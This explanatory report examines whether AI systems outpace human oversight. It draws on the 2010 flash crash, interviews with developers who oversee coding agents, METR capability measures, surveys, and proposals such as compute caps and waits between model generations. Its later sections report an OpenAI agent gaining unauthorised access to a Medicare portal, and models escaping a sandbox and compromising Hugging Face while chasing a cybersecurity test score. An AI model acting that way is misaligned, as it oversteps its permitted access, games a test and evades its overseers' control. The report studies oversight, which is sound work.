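On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, quickly recovered most of the loss, and closed 348 points down. Share traders in the United States had only minutes to react. The trading programs behind this "flash crash" were far simpler than today's AI, but they acted faster than the people responsible for them could follow. Investigators later reconstructed what happened almost second by second.

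### Half an hour on the stock market

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary by investigators from two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the summary, markets were already nervous about European government debt on the day of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It used a program to sell the 75,000 contracts, aiming for 9% of the number traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of price.

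The program's rule made sense only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of willing buyers. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very large numbers of contracts but hold few of them for long. They were soon selling the same contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the market traded 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even if nobody new wanted to own them.

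| Time on 6 May 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
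| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software applied the five-second pause under a rule set in advance, so nobody had to decide on it at the time. Bainbridge thought this kind of automatic response was necessary for failures that unfold within seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward.

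Pauses at individual firms had a much worse effect than the exchange's pause, which safely stopped everyone at once. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but customers' orders kept arriving, and with so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

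The exchanges reversed most of the harm. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so someone who had sold at half the normal price got nothing back. Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The final findings in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* are dated 30 September, almost five months later.

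The ideal test of the amplification claim would run the same system at two different speeds, and the flash crash comes closer to this than most real events. The same fund group had made a sale at least as large in the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The slower sale caused no comparable crash. But on 6 May the market was already under stress and the program was cruder, so speed was probably only part of the cause.

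Regulators then gave people more time. Rules that the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June required exchanges to pause trading in certain shares for five minutes, instead of five seconds, if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. In 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the regulator added a "limit up-limit down" mechanism, which prevents trades in a share after a large and sudden price move, and revised the market-wide halts, none of which had come into effect during the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an official advisory committee's view that the five-second pause had worked well on the day but might be too short if major news broke. People would then need time to take in the news as well as the prices.

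### Developers who cannot read everything

Software developers have more time than traders, but AI agents can write more code than developers can comfortably read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain in their own words what overseeing it meant.

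The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, told it about the project, and worked out a plan with it. Afterwards they reviewed what it had produced. They rarely watched the agent work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

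Dividing the work like this is a sensible response to being outpaced, because each piece is small enough for a person to understand. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code for serious software because colleagues' decisions would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. These habits count against the idea that people give up when a machine produces more than they can check.

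Reviewing the code was still hard. One developer spent a long time trying to change something as small as the font size, because the agent had written the code and the developer barely understood it. When asked to fix a mistake, an agent could also change other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to read everything again. If an agent needs four attempts to get something right, its user can end up reviewing all the code four times.

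To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took code to be correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it leads overseers to check less carefully where they are weakest. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

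Relying on tests is more defensible, since a good test can find faults that a tired reader would miss. But a test, like a formal proof, checks only what somebody thought to ask for. One developer suggested that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured what the product's designers wanted. They would then be checking a specification instead of the code.

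Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count errors, so their interviews show how oversight changes under pressure but not whether more faults reached users. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, and most worked for firms with plenty of money and tools. The tasks were also small, and agents can now do much longer ones, for which a quick look at the log and a final review may not be enough.

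Oversight gets harder when agents pass work to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems. Suppose an insurer uses five agents, each handling one stage of a claim, to process 60 claims an hour. Each claim passes between agents four times, which makes 240 handovers an hour. A supervisor checking them all would have 15 seconds for each, and once her time was full, any additional claims would go through unseen.

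The insurer could at least slow down or switch off all five agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two harder situations. In one, several organisations' agents share a platform under agreed rules, and no single organisation can control them all. In the other, agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority. The flash crash resembled the first situation. No trading firm could have stopped the others' programs, but the exchange where they all traded E-Minis could have.

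Reid and colleagues offer a framework for such failures and acknowledge gaps in the evidence about them. They also explain why software may be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Programmers can often test an agent's output automatically, and mistakes usually show up quickly, but in law a qualified person has to assess the work. Automatic testing, the shortcut that helped the developers most, would therefore be unavailable in many fields where people might want to use agents.

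### More mathematics than mathematicians can read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. All of them came from an internal model that the company had begun training on 28 August, less than six weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model's pace surprised even the company's own mathematicians. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician who checked one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to check them all.

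The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that the other two depended on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* by the Chinese news site 金融界 (2026). Within three days, OpenAI had withdrawn or changed about 2% of the manuscripts. People caught these errors before almost anyone had built on the faulty results, so the harm was slight. A mistake in a result that hundreds of later papers relied on would be much harder to undo.

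Volume is less of a problem when a computer can check the proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. This is some evidence that machine checking can let people keep up with a system that produces proofs much faster than they can read them, although three cases are too few to show much.

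Someone still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena's post counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same manuscript. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code might think a computer had verified the whole result. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Comparing two statements takes much less work than checking a long proof, so people could plausibly make that comparison for all 290 theorems.

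The Human Mathematics Association objected to the release for another reason. 金融界 reported that the group complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the group's statement. On this view, something is lost even if every proof is right, because mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

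arXiv, the website where mathematicians and physicists usually post papers before publication, had just tried to limit volume directly. From 1 October it allowed each person to submit only two papers a month, a change that shared a headline with OpenAI's release in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

arXiv's limit applies to each person, so if more people submit, the total can still grow beyond what its moderators can handle. The limit also doesn't apply to other websites. At two papers a month, one person would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's manuscripts on arXiv, but OpenAI posted them all on the software-sharing site GitHub in one day.

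### A breach that took months to report

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent used an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament.

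| What people did | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office and other central bodies had all heard | 19 September | 4 |

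The process took three months, but only part of the delay is good evidence that machines have outpaced people. OpenAI discovered the breach through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Reading a billion runs at one second each would take almost 32 years, so nobody could have found the breach just by reading. The number of runs plausibly explains the first 54 days of the delay, though better automatic monitoring might have raised an alarm much sooner.

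After 12 August, OpenAI knew what had happened but took at least 29 days to tell the agency. It then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. People could have closed this part of the oversight gap with their existing knowledge and staff. An agreed contact and a deadline for reporting would have helped, however fast the agent was. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

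OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The delay therefore does not seem to have made the agent's own actions more damaging. But the weakness remained in the portal throughout those months, and someone who meant harm could have found it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed more than one Australian government website without authorisation that June. It called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and apologised for both the breach and its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the risks of AI had been exposed, although he also described the company as constructive since the breach became known. His government set up a taskforce and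 began a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

### From these cases to superintelligence

The flash crash and the Medicare breach both support the premise that machines can make mistakes faster than people can correct them. They support much less strongly the premise that the damage will be irreversible. The exchanges could cancel trades because they had a record of each one and authority over both sides. OpenAI could withdraw its manuscripts with a short notice, but nobody could cancel the release of an engineered virus or a missile already in flight.

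People could also recognise these failures once they looked. A share price of one penny was obviously wrong, and mathematicians agree on what a sign error is. If a superintelligence gave a government bad advice on reforming its economy, experts might still be arguing ten years later about whether the advice was bad. Most of the systems also did narrow jobs, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them tried to stop people from correcting it, which a misaligned superintelligence might well do.

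These cases also cannot show how often outpacing leads to harm, because nearly all of them became known when something went wrong. Fast trading programs run every working day without causing a crash, and most of OpenAI's billions of agent runs presumably involved no break-in. A fair estimate would have to include these uneventful runs, which would make outpacing look safer, but also the failures that nobody has noticed. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, until OpenAI went back through its records.

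## Measurements of pace, forecasts and opinion surveys

To show that AI is outpacing people, researchers would have to track over several years both how much AI systems can do and how quickly people and their institutions can understand and respond to it. They have several measures of the first but almost none of the second.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It gives AI agents tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do many of the same tasks. It calculates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

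*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to work that would take a skilled person more than three working days, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the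 rest. Its supervisor could not have judged from a task's length whether to trust the result.

The rate of growth depends on which tasks and years METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The last column below follows from the doubling times.

| Set of tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
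| Original 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original 170 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

AI is improving quickly at such tasks at any of these rates, but the resulting forecasts differ widely. Over two years, the slowest rate gives a 13-fold increase and the fastest about a 300-fold one.

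Estimates for single models are uncertain too. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12.

Even specialists find the trend hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

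### Checking long tasks, and tasks that need judgement

Time horizons measure agents' ability at tasks, and they can stay the same while institutions speed up or slow down. Suppose agents go from 27-hour tasks to 270-hour tasks in a year. If checking a result takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the time a reviewer needs for each result rises from 2.7 hours to 27. If better tests cut checking to a hundredth of the time the work takes by hand, the reviewer still needs 2.7 hours. People have fallen behind only in the first case, although the time horizon is the same in both.

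METR's standard tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can apply, so they are the tasks on which oversight is easiest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on work that takes more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. People might therefore be slow to notice if AI overtook them at such work.

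Choosing which experiments to run also takes judgement, and AI has already done better than experts at it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

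This result matters because AI companies have relied on people to choose experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, says that people still set the direction of research, pick out promising ideas and findings, and make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. *TasteVal* suggests that AI could soon take over part of that role. But its researchers supplied the problems, and a model that solves problems well may still be poor at judging which problems matter or whether a new system is safe to release.

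### Progress inside the AI companies

AI agents do much worse on everyday research work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI published estimates in November 2026 of how often its agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
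| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures suggest that agents complete half of the tasks that take a person two or three hours, so their horizon on this work is far below 27 hours. The figures also suggest rapid progress. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon probably more than doubled in seven months.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts of imminent superintelligence based on time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from real work at Google. He is right that a benchmark result is a poor guide to what an agent can do unaided in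 a real company. But an 80% threshold can exaggerate the difference. If a quarter of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or too badly described to complete, even the most capable agent could not succeed more than 75% of the time. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks.

Google DeepMind reported on its own pace in October 2026 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

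That last figure shows that people were still involved, but not how much they understood or how long they spent. If the other 12% of changes took no time and the 88% took as long as before, the process would be only 1.14 times as fast. If each of the 88% needed one minute of human attention instead of an hour, the process could be many times faster, and oversight might be much weaker.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. As Thorstad argues, ideas get harder to find, so a lab might need increasing help from AI just to keep progress steady. Alternatively, the lab's position may have changed between October and late November.

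METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

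A doubling in the pace of progress does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the doubling as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Extra research labour had roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about such bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

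### Different measures, different trends

Whether progress is speeding up also depends on what researchers measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further. METR calculated from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Two broader indices of capability show no such acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. Loss also leaves out a large part of how developers make models useful. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches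 models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks a more fundamental difficulty is that no scale of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one extra degree always means the same increase in temperature. A time horizon that goes from one hour to two and then to four is growing exponentially, but the same progress is a straight line if each doubling counts as one step. Lewis concludes that without a proper scale, nobody can establish whether AI capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

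This weakens any claim that AI is getting further ahead of people at a particular rate. It does less to weaken the simpler claim that machines can now do things they could not do a year ago, because that claim doesn't depend on a scale. To measure oversight, people could also avoid the problem by counting something concrete, such as the faulty changes that get past reviewers each month.

### The missing measure of human speed

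Chan and colleagues found little data of this kind. They note that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, and they propose that companies examine past work to find out how effective oversight was. They also suggest recording how researchers divide their time and how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. If high-stakes use and faults both rose at the same time, that would be a serious warning. Retrospective studies would take the most effort, which may be one reason figures on capability are so much easier to find.

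Anthropic has started to publish something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If several companies published such figures for a few years, readers could see whether oversight was keeping up inside those companies.

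Nobody has a comparable figure for governments, courts or regulators. The time taken to pass a law would be a poor substitute, because a legislature can pass a bad law quickly or spend years on a good one. Delays in responding to incidents, such as OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, might be more useful. Records from many incidents could show whether responses were getting faster, although researchers would have to account for how difficult each incident was. Even if response times stayed the same, people could fall behind if incidents became more frequent, which is the concern behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century. Chan and colleagues also mention that faster progress could instead prompt governments to pay attention and introduce reforms.

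### What experts and the public expect

Surveys can collect informed guesses where measurements do not exist, but small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, as Rost notes. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the median date was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since occupations consist of tasks.

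Their questions about control had the same problem. Respondents who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. These answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are too unstable to measure it. They are also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

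In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question covered only one route to such a system, so someone could give that answer and still expect another route to succeed soon.

The Pew Research Center came closer to asking about institutional readiness in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and 53% of them had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Among 5,410 American adults, 62% felt the same. Low confidence could reflect doubts about officials' competence or motives as well as their speed. Forecasting whether AI will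 outpace human decision-making also requires predicting both how fast AI will advance and how quickly legislatures and courts will adapt, and AI experts have no special knowledge of the second.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Someone could answer "too fast" because they fear for their job, without having a view on whether regulators can keep up. The poll is therefore much better evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI's pace than that their institutions are falling behind it.

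## Proposals to limit how fast or how far AI outruns people

People can narrow the oversight gap by getting better at oversight or by reducing how much AI systems need. The second approach means building less capable systems, running them more slowly, or waiting longer between generations. By late 2026 even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such limits, though campaigners wanted much stricter ones.

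### A conditional ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

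Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would need the public's consent. The Statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or how governments would enforce the ban.

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The case for an early ban depends heavily on the premise that the first serious accident would be irreversible, leaving nobody to legislate.

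Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. According to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 British MPs and peers backed the UK bill in September 2026, but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

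Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban traits that its sponsors say AI already in use has. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to enforce. Nobody can test whether a system exceeds people in virtually all domains until somebody has built it, and by then a ban on development has failed. A workable law needs a threshold that developers and inspectors can recognise before a system is built.

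### Caps on computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), who works at the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on AI defined partly by computation. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks this combination, such as a highly intelligent but narrow program, or a general one that needs constant human direction.

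Companies would first have to measure and report the computation they use. Governments would then set hard caps on how much a developer may use to train a system and how much anyone may use to run it. The training cap would keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap would keep them from working too quickly.

A cap on training would not be enough by itself. Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups more effective than any human organisation. A company with a permitted model could approach this just by buying more chips to run it on. A cap on the computation used to run models would limit both their speed and the number of copies, provided that inspectors counted copies working together as one system. For example, if one copy at human speed uses one unit of computation per second, a cap of 100 units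 per second would allow 100 copies at human speed or one copy at up to 100 times human speed, but not 100 copies running faster than human speed.

Aguirre would enforce the caps through law and through security features in the chips themselves, like those in modern phones. Only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check compliance through the supply chain. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, but exempt developers of more limited ones.

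The main technical objection to a fixed cap on computation is that computation is becoming a poorer guide to ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. If developers needed half as much computation each year to get the same result, then after three years they could get results under the cap that would originally have taken eight times as much computation.

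Regulators could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would have to know about improvements that companies keep secret, and a cap that kept falling would eventually cover computers in ordinary offices and universities. Caps therefore seem better suited to delaying AI progress than to holding AI at one level permanently. Aguirre himself thinks longer-term containment would require international agreements.

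### Thresholds tied to human ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

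Although their company is trying to build superintelligence, Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, superintelligence could make risks worse by outpacing people even if it is obedient.

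The proposal has no enforcement yet, and Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a 2023 essay on governing superintelligence, OpenAI had already called for strong public oversight but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for it.

It does suggest a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model's prediction error averages b bits per token, then:

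Perplexity = 2ᵇ

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's perplexity depends on which text the developer uses and how it divides that text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character text equally well, each with a total error of 500 bits. The model that divides the text into 250 tokens has an error of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, while the model that divides it into 200 tokens has an error of 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7.

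Both models make an error of half a bit per character, so developers could answer this part of the objection simply by comparing errors per character on an agreed text that none of them had used in training. O'Shei's other objection, that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other people's computer systems, is harder to answer. O'Shei would rather test agents' behaviour in isolated environments. Perplexity scores also include no reference point for human ability, so they can't show by themselves how far a system exceeds people. OpenAI partly deals with this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters for oversight.

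### A waiting period between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the process by which AI improves AI. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

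Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A fixed wait of fourteen days matters more as progress speeds up. If each generation of AI took half as long to develop as the one before, starting at 64 days, ten generations would take about 128 days.

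| Wait before each new generation | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 128 days |
| 14 days | 268 days |
| 60 days | 2 years |
| 90 days | 2.8 years |

Any fixed wait between generations would keep the interval from shrinking towards zero, so the runaway growth in Bostrom's worked example could not happen in this way. But a wait does not limit how much better each generation is. A company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, or avoid the wait by describing a large improvement as a minor update. Outsiders would find it hard to check which model had helped to write a piece of code.

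### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI had by then paused some of its own work twice. In July 2026 its models escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

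OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting pause.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Constantin links it to an agent that had escaped a training sandbox.

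| | August 2026 | 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Safeguards OpenAI described afterwards | Stronger isolation from the internet, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | No live internet access during frontier training, and an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet |

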